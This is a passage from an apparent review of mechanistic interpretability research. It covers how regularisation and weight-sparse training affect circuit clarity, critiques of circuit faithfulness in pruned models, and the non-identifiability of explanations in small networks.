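Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the workings of those networks for later study. These percentages depend on a strict definition of a circle and on a sample that included many networks with weakened attention. Still, they show that a published circuit can be far from typical, even on a task with a neat mathematical solution.

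*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In a pizza network with modulus 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 is about 3.9. The neuron narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and neurons with other spacings rule out all but one. Because this account covers both algorithms, it can't predict where they differ, such as the pizza's trouble with opposite numbers.

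### Varying weight decay in other small networks

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained small transformers to classify sequences of brackets, a task where several rules fit the training data. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. Without it, 18 of 30 learned a rule based on the first symbol and got about 55% of unfamiliar test sequences right. The study suggests that weight decay removes leftover features that make no difference on familiar inputs. If so, an explanation of one network trained with weight decay is more likely to hold for another.

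Weight decay also changes how many features a network represents. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), weak weight decay led to strong superposition, with nearly every feature represented. With strong weight decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. Representing fewer features makes them easier to separate, but the network leaves out the rest.

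*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Networks that learned several tasks at once needed about 6.3 directions for their solutions at a weight decay of 0.3 but only about 4.3 at 0.5 or more, which the paper describes as denser superposition. However, it counts directions in weight space, while the toy model counts features in the activations. Stronger weight decay made the networks more compact in both cases, and a network can become compact either by dropping features or by making them share dimensions.

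Features can share a representation in an orderly way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and restore it, on words that occur together in ordinary text. Related words ended up close together, and the months of the year formed a circle. The paper argues that weight decay favours such arrangements because exploiting what words have in common takes smaller weights than filtering out interference one feature at a time.

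Initialisation matters as well as regularisation. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared penalising neurons' activity with giving them negative initial biases, which made them less active from the start of training. The network with negative initial biases and no penalty reached a lower loss than the best penalised network, and its neurons were about as likely to have a single meaning. A stronger penalty left fewer polysemantic neurons, but too strong a penalty hurt performance.

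All of these networks are small, and most of the tasks are artificial. None of the studies trained a full-size language model at several strengths of weight decay and compared the circuits.

### Dropout and backup parts

Dropout encourages redundancy more directly. Suppose it switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step and doubles the output of the rest to keep the average signal the same. A signal of 1 carried by one neuron then arrives as either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. If two neurons each carry half the signal, the variance is 0.5. These values match the sum-of-squares row of the table, so dropout favours spreading a signal across neurons for much the same reason as weight decay.

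Self-repair can also arise without dropout, so it must have other causes too. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would make spares useful. Rushing and Nanda point to evidence for the idea that each layer makes a small correction to the current prediction. Later layers would then automatically make up some of what an ablated layer failed to contribute. Weight decay may also contribute, because it adds little penalty for reading the same signal from several places.

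McGrath and colleagues had no matching model with dropout, so they could not tell whether dropout adds to self-repair. Experiments on smaller networks suggest that dropout may increase redundancy. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout of 20% or 50%, all six networks learned modular addition, each using between five and nine frequencies. The cosine formula explained 71% to 89% of the variance in their logits, compared with 95% for the main network. Nanda and colleagues attribute this partly to the redundancy that dropout requires and partly to ending training too soon.

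*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tested 40% dropout in networks that classify photographs. In VGG networks, which lack residual connections, each neuron's meaning became clearer, but more neurons duplicated each other. ResNets, which have them, barely changed. In some architectures, dropout can therefore make individual neurons easier to interpret while adding parts to the circuit.

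### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, designed a penalty specifically to make networks easy to read. They call the method brain-inspired modular training, because long connections between nerve cells cost a brain space and energy. Each artificial neuron gets a position in space, and each connection costs its length times the size of its weight:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum \text{length} \times |\text{weight}|$$

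The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all connections were the same length, this would be an ordinary penalty on the sum of weight sizes. A weight of 0.5 is penalised three times as much over a distance of 3 as over a distance of 1, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer whenever that lowers the penalty. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged because each neuron keeps its connections.

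In one test, a network that had to compute two formulas with different inputs split into two halves with no visible connections between them. Another network, trained on addition modulo 59, formed three modules that were visible in a simple drawing of its weights. In two of these modules, the numbers lay on circles that lined up with individual neurons. A penalty on weight sizes should produce this alignment, since rotating the circles away from the neurons would increase the penalty.

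Removing any one of the three modules cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module therefore probably supplies part of the evidence, like the frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but if each module usually had the right answer, the other two would usually still give it after one was removed.

Nanda and colleagues had earlier tried penalising the ordinary sum of the weights' sizes instead of using weight decay, and none of those networks generalised. They suspected that this penalty concentrates the computation in too few neurons for the trigonometric method. Liu and colleagues' network learned a circular solution despite a related penalty, but its task was easier because it trained on 80% of the possible pairs instead of 30%.

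Performance usually fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, though the error on one formula rose about elevenfold from a very low level. The modules were also sensitive to the starting weights. Random changes of about a millionth led to noticeably different connections, although the overall tree shape remained. A detailed diagram of one network may therefore not fit another trained in almost the same way.

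Liu and colleagues tested the method only on toy problems and said it might not work on larger ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* later used a stricter method, limiting the number of nonzero weights in language models, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss.

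## Training language models with few connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI developed the stricter method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched both these models and ordinary dense ones for the circuits behind 20 small programming tasks. If training conditions are the main reason clean circuits are rare, the circuits in the sparse models should be much easier to follow.

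### How the weights stay at zero

The models closely follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser updates the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.

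A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The training program keeps all the weights at first, steadily reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, and then holds that number at the target. It is also designed to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop responding to any input. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

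A penalty on the number of nonzero weights would also favour few connections, but gradient descent can't minimise it directly, because shrinking a weight slightly doesn't change the count unless the weight reaches exactly zero. A fixed limit on the count avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to the penalty, which gave a slightly higher loss than the fixed limit at every level of sparsity.

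The results depend on more than weight sparsity. At several points in each layer, the models keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values. Moderate activation sparsity improved the trade-off between small circuits and good predictions, but too much worsened it. A separate dense table records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store this.

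In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains the reason for restricting weights. Activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, but an active feature may still connect to many others. Some of those connections, called interference weights, exist only because the features' directions overlap, and they do nothing useful. Gao considers weight sparsity a straightforward way to rule them out, because it sets most possible connections to exactly zero.

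### Pruning a model down to one task

In most of the 20 tasks, the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as whether a file name implies reading or writing, or whether a line begins a "for" loop or a "while" loop. To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues divided the model into small parts called nodes. Each neuron is a node, and so is each residual channel at the points where a layer reads from it or writes to it.

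Attention heads also divide into nodes. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to attend, then collects values from those positions. Queries, keys and values are short lists of numbers, and each number is a node.

The search for a circuit then has four steps:

1. Every node gets a switch. When the switch is off, the node always outputs its average activation over the training data.
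2. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to lower the loss on the task, with a penalty for each node that stays on.
3. The program finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a fixed target loss, the same for every model.
4. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

The switches are set the same way for every prompt and token position, so the circuit has to work across the whole task. For each model and task, Gao and colleagues made 256 pruning runs with different settings. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's logits, because its probabilities were often badly off, and conceded that this may not be justified. As a check, they ablated the finished circuits in the full models, which then did very badly on the tasks.

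Comparing circuits by their number of edges favours sparse models, even when the circuits have the same number of nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model in which each node receives two connections has 20. Reducing the number of edges is part of the reason for training sparse models, since a person has to follow every edge, but a smaller count doesn't necessarily reflect a simpler algorithm.

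### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. A model that reaches the end of the text has to remember which mark opened it. As OpenAI describes it, the circuit for this task uses five residual channels, two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values. It works as follows:

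1. The embedding records a double quotation mark in one residual channel and a single one in another.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron distinguishes the two kinds.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the text attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end.
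4. The copied signal raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The head's query seemed to be constant, so the head would attend to a quotation mark whatever the current token was. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value throughout ordinary Python code. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Fixing the query therefore lost about 18% of the head's contribution to reducing the loss.

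They also found that the channel receiving the copied signal was positive inside double quotation marks, negative inside single ones and near zero elsewhere, both in ordinary code and in the task prompts. This circuit comes close to meeting all four demands for a clean explanation, but it is one of their best examples, and they note that not all nodes have such clear meanings.

### Brackets and variable types

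Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The activation of one residual channel represents nesting depth, and an attention head averages this signal over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full, unpruned model. They also fooled it into the opposite error by adding a crafted code comment. These tests are demanding because the explanation has to predict unusual mistakes in the full model.

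The account of the bracket circuit is less complete than the one for quotation marks. It describes six channels with 283 edges, but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that add another 1,217 edges. Some of the omitted parts are redundant, even though training strictly limited the number of connections. One attention layer mostly amplifies a signal written by an earlier layer. Replacing the later layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for replacing it with zero.

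For a third task, the model has to track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position where the program sets the variable's type. When the name appears again, another head attends to that record and copies the type forward. This account involves seven attention channels with 100 edges. Gao and colleagues call it partial and say that it may be difficult to understand without prompts made for the task.

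### Capability, size and cost

The 16-fold difference in circuit size is an average across tasks, between sparse and dense models that predicted Python code about equally well. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer to be nonzero, circuits became smaller but predictions got worse. Larger sparse models could have smaller circuits without predicting worse, or predict better with circuits of the same size. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

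How simple a circuit is to explain depends on its activations as well as its size. To explain a node completely, a researcher has to explain how strongly it activates, unless it only matters whether the node is on or off. Gao and colleagues tested whether on and off were enough by replacing each node's activations in a circuit with one of two values. This often worked, but it tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, whereas circuits tended to be smaller in models with fewer.

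Larger models have so far brought benefits only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, beyond which Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. For comparison, GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, nearly all of them nonzero.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because modern AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once, which doesn't help when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues estimate that one common chip, Nvidia's H100, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion, a sixteenth as many, with its general-purpose circuits. Many neurons also stop activating during training, and because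 the models start out dense, the early steps take as much computing power as ordinary training.

This makes the extra compute a poor measure of how useful a tangled network is. A chip designed for sparse models would reduce it, though Gao and colleagues argue that the chip would still be less efficient than dense computation. They don't expect anyone to train the most advanced models this way. Gao calls the need to train a special model a drawback, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

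### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, challenged the method for finding these circuits. Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple English stories and set them three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach";
- choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him";
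- choosing a full stop or a question mark.

The main result largely held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models isn't just a result of counting edges. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four experiments suggested that they often failed to describe what the full model was doing.

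The simplest test used a nonsense task in which Drori asked for "is" after sentences about a male name and "when" after sentences about a female one. No story would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from a model with 10,000, and some of these combinations may produce the required answers even though the full model never uses them together.

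Drori examined a pronoun circuit that uses one attention head. In the full model, the head attends from the last word to the name. The circuit lacks the nodes that compute where to attend, so its head attends equally to every position. It still succeeds, because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A researcher who studied only the circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

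Individual nodes also changed roles after pruning. In the pruned model for the punctuation task, one node was active on questions and close to zero elsewhere, so it looked like a question detector. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. Another node responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterward.

The last experiment tested the circuits on new inputs. For the task with two people, Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female person. A circuit can get these right by matching the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning from 100 random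 starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

Part of the problem is the rescaling of the residual stream that also causes some self-repair. Suppose the full model's stream has length 10 and its component towards the right answer is 1, a tenth of the length. A pruned model's component might be only 0.5, but if its stream has length 2, that is a quarter of the length. After both streams are rescaled to the same length, the pruned model's component is larger. When Drori forced the pruned model to use the full model's scaling, circuits became much larger. These circuits did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one.

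Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with values they take on other inputs instead of with one fixed average, and it swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. They defended using averages by arguing that pushing a model into an unusual state should usually harm its performance, which would make circuits look larger than they are. The nonsense task weakens this defence, because pruning searches for the unusual states that improve performance.

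However, Drori set switched-off nodes to zero rather than to their averages, because that usually gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but praised the evidence that nodes change their roles. Another suggested ablating whichever combination of the discarded nodes raises the loss most. A circuit that works only because the right combination of nodes is missing would fail this test.

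*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and its abstract still describes the validation of the circuits as rigorous. That is fair for some of the circuits, since the bracket explanation correctly predicted errors in a full model and the quotation mark channel had the same meaning in ordinary code as in the task. The 16-fold difference in average size is less secure, because it depends on pruning for every task. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method that rewards faithfulness, and thinks the criticism does not affect weight-sparse training itself.

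Testing whether a circuit is necessary reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for small sets of neurons behind 16 predictions in simple stories. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost perfectly on average, and removing them typically cut the probability of the predicted word to about 12% of its original value. For some prompts, though, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model had other ways to produce the same word. Each circuit was also found for a single prompt, which is easier than finding one that works for a whole task.

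### Describing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) removes a single weight from an otherwise intact model, instead of pruning the model, to find the inputs on which that weight matters. A language model reads the examples where the removal changes the predictions most and writes up to 100 small Python functions that test the nearby tokens. One function, written for a weight in Gao and colleagues' model, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

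Scoring a test takes two more runs. In one, the weight is present only where the test is true, and in the other, only where it is false. With $L$ as the loss of the intact model and $\Delta$ as the increase in loss when the weight is gone everywhere,

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{true}} - L}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{false}} - L}{\Delta}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the test is true cuts the increase to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the test is false cuts the increase to 0.00085, so the inverse score is 0.15. This weight meets both score thresholds for being interpretable, which are a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse score of at most 0.25. The test must also be true at no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a test that is always true would describe every weight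 perfectly.

The study compared four models and checked the descriptions on text that the model that wrote them had not seen. Its strictest measure counts only weights that pass reliably across different samples of text.

| Model | Connections | Training text | Nonzero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori | Sparse | Simple stories | 9.6% |
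| Drori | Dense | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | Varied text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because both learned from the same stories. The sparse model had more than six times as large a share of interpretable weights as the dense one. On looser measures, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for ICML, reports higher shares and a smaller gap, with 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for the dense ones. Stricter checking widens the gap because many of the dense models' successes were due to chance. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across new samples of text, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

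The percentages depend heavily on the method. Using a different language model to write the descriptions shifted the results by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The tests can refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters only when a passage is about a person. One weight in a circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the test could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when it could refer back to the previous eight.

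A description that passes the test states when a weight matters, not what it computes, but it can reveal more than a description of the whole neuron. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that seemed to detect verbs of speech. Among its 20 most important input weights, six responded to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", three suppressed the neuron on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven responded to punctuation.

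These results answer part of Drori's criticism, because searching over combinations of nodes could not have produced them. They are weaker evidence that dense models are tangled, because thousands of weights in a dense model may together perform one simple computation, as the neurons in the modular addition network do, even if no single weight has a short description.

### Bridges to a dense model

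A sparse model can be used to explain an ordinary dense one only if the two work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues tried to link them directly using "bridges". They took an existing dense model and trained a sparse model with the same number of layers alongside it. At each layer, one part of the bridge converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another part does the reverse.

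The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, but training adds two requirements. When a bridge converts one model's activations, the result should match the other model's real activations. A computation that starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other should also still give the dense model's answer. The sparse model therefore has to follow the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its final predictions.

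Gao and colleagues used bridges to change the behaviour of a four-layer dense model:

1. They found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks.
2. They calculated how its activation differs between the two kinds of prompt.
3. They converted this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string.

The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose too, but less steeply.

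The dense model therefore contains a direction that affects the choice of quotation mark, and the sparse model helped to find it. But the dense model may not compute the choice through the same few connections, because training the bridges rewards conversions that work in the dense model, and many different circuits could produce the same signal. One could also find such a direction by taking the dense model's average activations on each kind of string and subtracting one average from the other. A comparison with that simpler method would show how much the bridge adds.

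Two other observations suggest that sparse and dense models behave alike. They predict largely the same tokens poorly, and the match is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak evidence about their circuits, because any competent model should do well on predictable tokens. Dense models of similar capability also made the bracket error on long lists, which is more informative because that error was predicted from the sparse circuit. However, another mechanism that averages over the preceding text would be vulnerable to the same error.

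The experiments show that a language model can perform several programming tasks with circuits small enough for a person to follow. Dense models may use similar circuits for some of those tasks, but the evidence covers only a few simple behaviours. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for recurring patterns in them. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important behaviour, such as deception, rather than on everything a large model does. They acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

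### Making a trained model sparse

Making an already trained model sparse would avoid most of the compute needed to train a sparse model from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025) continued training existing models of up to 7 billion parameters with a penalty on attention connections. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4% of those connections, and the circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. These models are hundreds of times larger than the sparse ones that Gao and colleagues could interpret. But the method makes only attention sparse, so the neurons remain as densely connected as before.

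*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites trained weight matrices as products of sparse matrices, in models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a finished model further to concentrate the circuit for a chosen behaviour. An explanation of the retrained model applies to the original only if the extra training preserved the mechanism.

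Deleting weights can make a network look tidier without making its circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a transformer that classifies images. The remaining weights divided more clearly into modules, and the circuits for individual image classes had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as those in the dense model. But deleting that many weights would by itself shrink the circuits by about this much. At the same fidelity, the circuits had slightly more nodes than those in the dense model. With a different kind of ablation, one of the models with 90% of its weights removed no longer differed clearly from the dense one.

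Deletion can also destroy the circuit that a researcher wants to study. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2. Removing at least half of the attention heads, starting with those that had the smallest weights, eliminated the heads that write the answer, and performance fell almost to chance. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons by the same rule left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place, but the name-copying heads now made the model less likely to choose the correct name, and it did so only 17.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had left the MLPs out of their explanation, so checking that their heads were still present would have missed the damage.

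## The view that the standard of explanation is at fault

Many of Drori's pruned circuits scored well and looked interpretable but did not describe what the full model was doing. Whether these circuits, and most published ones, count as explanations depends on the test, so any estimate of how rare clean explanations are partly reflects how researchers test them. Almost nothing passes the strictest tests, and under looser ones a single tiny network can have thousands of explanations that contradict each other.

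### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. It borrows the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria.

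They tested the criteria that go with two strategies for explaining a network:

- "Where-then-what" starts by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts do. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small this way.
- "What-then-where" starts with a possible algorithm and then looks for neurons whose activity matches its steps.

Méloux and colleagues' main example was a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and only 18 connections. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, and they tried two by hand. One checks that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that the inputs are not both 1 (NAND). The other checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

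| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | Only A is 1 | Only B is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses. Researchers have to compare the intermediate steps, which they can do by intervening on the network. Suppose they think certain neurons carry the value of A OR B. They run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but overwrite those neurons with their activity from a run on 0 and 0. In the OR and NAND algorithm, A OR B is now 0 while A NAND B is still 1, so the output should change from 1 to 0. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every such swap, the proposed match between the neurons and the algorithm gets a perfect score.

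Méloux and colleagues found 159 different matches with perfect scores in this one network, including matches for both algorithms. Using where-then-what, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways, giving about 45,500 readings in total.

One neuron can be interpreted as more than one logic gate because its activity varies by degree, while a gate is either on or off. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

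The counts grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median counts were 38 interpreted circuits and 8 perfect matches. With five, they were 910,000 and 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

### How much the counts mean

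The explanations differ less than one would expect from such large numbers. If a circuit works equally well with or without each of six connections, it counts as 2⁶ = 64 circuits, although a researcher would describe all of them in much the same way. The two readings of the adding neuron are also rough summaries of the same activity, and anyone who plotted that activity would see both.

Arithmetic also explains part of the growth with size. A network with five neurons per hidden layer has 40 connections instead of 10, so it has about a billion times as many candidate sets of connections, but the number of interpreted circuits grew only about 24,000-fold. The tests therefore exclude a larger share of the candidates in larger networks, though they still leave far more than one.

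XOR is also unusually easy to explain in several ways. It has only four different inputs, apart from a little added noise, and one yes-or-no output. Only 16 two-input logic gates are possible, so a neuron will often match one by coincidence. In modular addition, an explanation has to fit many logits for thousands of questions, which is how Zhong and colleagues could tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

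When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. A network with less spare capacity may have fewer parts that a researcher can include or leave out freely. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks but also have far more parts, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

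To see whether the problem persists in larger networks, they trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But they had made those layers only three neurons wide to make the search feasible, so the test was a smaller increase in scale than it sounds. They accept that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

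### Is there one true explanation?

Having several explanations is not always a fault. Physicists can describe a moving object with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to ask whether a unique explanation is achievable. They suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need one.

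That works only when the explanations agree on everything a researcher could test, not just on the tests already done. Some of Drori's circuits passed the original test but failed on sentences about two people of the same gender. In that case, several circuits passing was a sign that the test was too weak.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In the XOR experiments, several explanations were often equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues ask why a completely different account should be rejected because it has one extra node. They prefer stricter criteria, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a reason given for any part left out. They also recommend testing each explanation in several independent ways.

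By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network which has learned to handle new inputs already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps it takes from input to output. The researcher's job is to extract that explanation. If they are right, two explanations can predict the same outputs and yet differ in whether they are true, because only one may describe the steps the network takes.

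They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, a pocket calculator and a person doing long multiplication get the same answers, but a description of one is a poor explanation of the other. The scores researchers usually report for circuits measure behavioural faithfulness.

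The distinction is useful, but it does not remove the ambiguity in the XOR network, because the perfect matches there already agreed with the network's internal activity on every swap. The complete list of a network's activations is unique but long, and different people can shorten it in different ways. For example, the adding neuron has one activity level for each input, and the choice between OR and AND arises only when someone summarises those levels.

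Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need to assume that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, present it as a conjecture, and say that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless without it. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on sets of faulty heuristics. So even if every network contains an explanation, people may not be able to understand it.

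A more basic problem is that researchers have no agreed way to decide where one circuit ends and another begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) tried to describe training as a kind of natural selection among circuits and found that the description depended on what counts as a circuit. The essay concludes that this question, which had looked like a technical detail, is the main source of confusion.

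### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A standard can also be so loose that it accepts explanations of networks with nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common method of analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

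The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond even in a dead fish. Searching a network for the parts that matter to a behaviour carries a similar risk, since a researcher may score thousands of neurons and connections and keep the best.

The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that methods including SAEs, probes and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of such networks. Heap and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on transformers with random weights. The SAE features scored about as well on an automatic measure of interpretability as those from trained transformers, across different layers and model sizes.

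This result makes sense because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so its activations still differ from one word to another. An SAE trained on those activations could find a feature with a clear meaning, such as one that responds to the word "Paris". But the feature would reflect a pattern in the text, and the network would not be using it for anything.

A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of a mechanism. Interventions that change a learned behaviour are stronger evidence, because a random network has no such behaviour to change. For example, intervening on one feature restored most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on questions with a harmful purpose.

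*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would report its uncertainty and compare it with specific alternatives, instead of asking only whether it seems to fit. For a circuit, one simple alternative would be the same number of parts chosen at random. A faithfulness score of 0.87 is much stronger evidence for the circuit if random sets score 0.1 than if they score 0.8.

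### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) had already applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research. It tested whether each circuit preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depended on that circuit alone, and whether all of the circuit's parts were needed. Circuits deliberately built into a model met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

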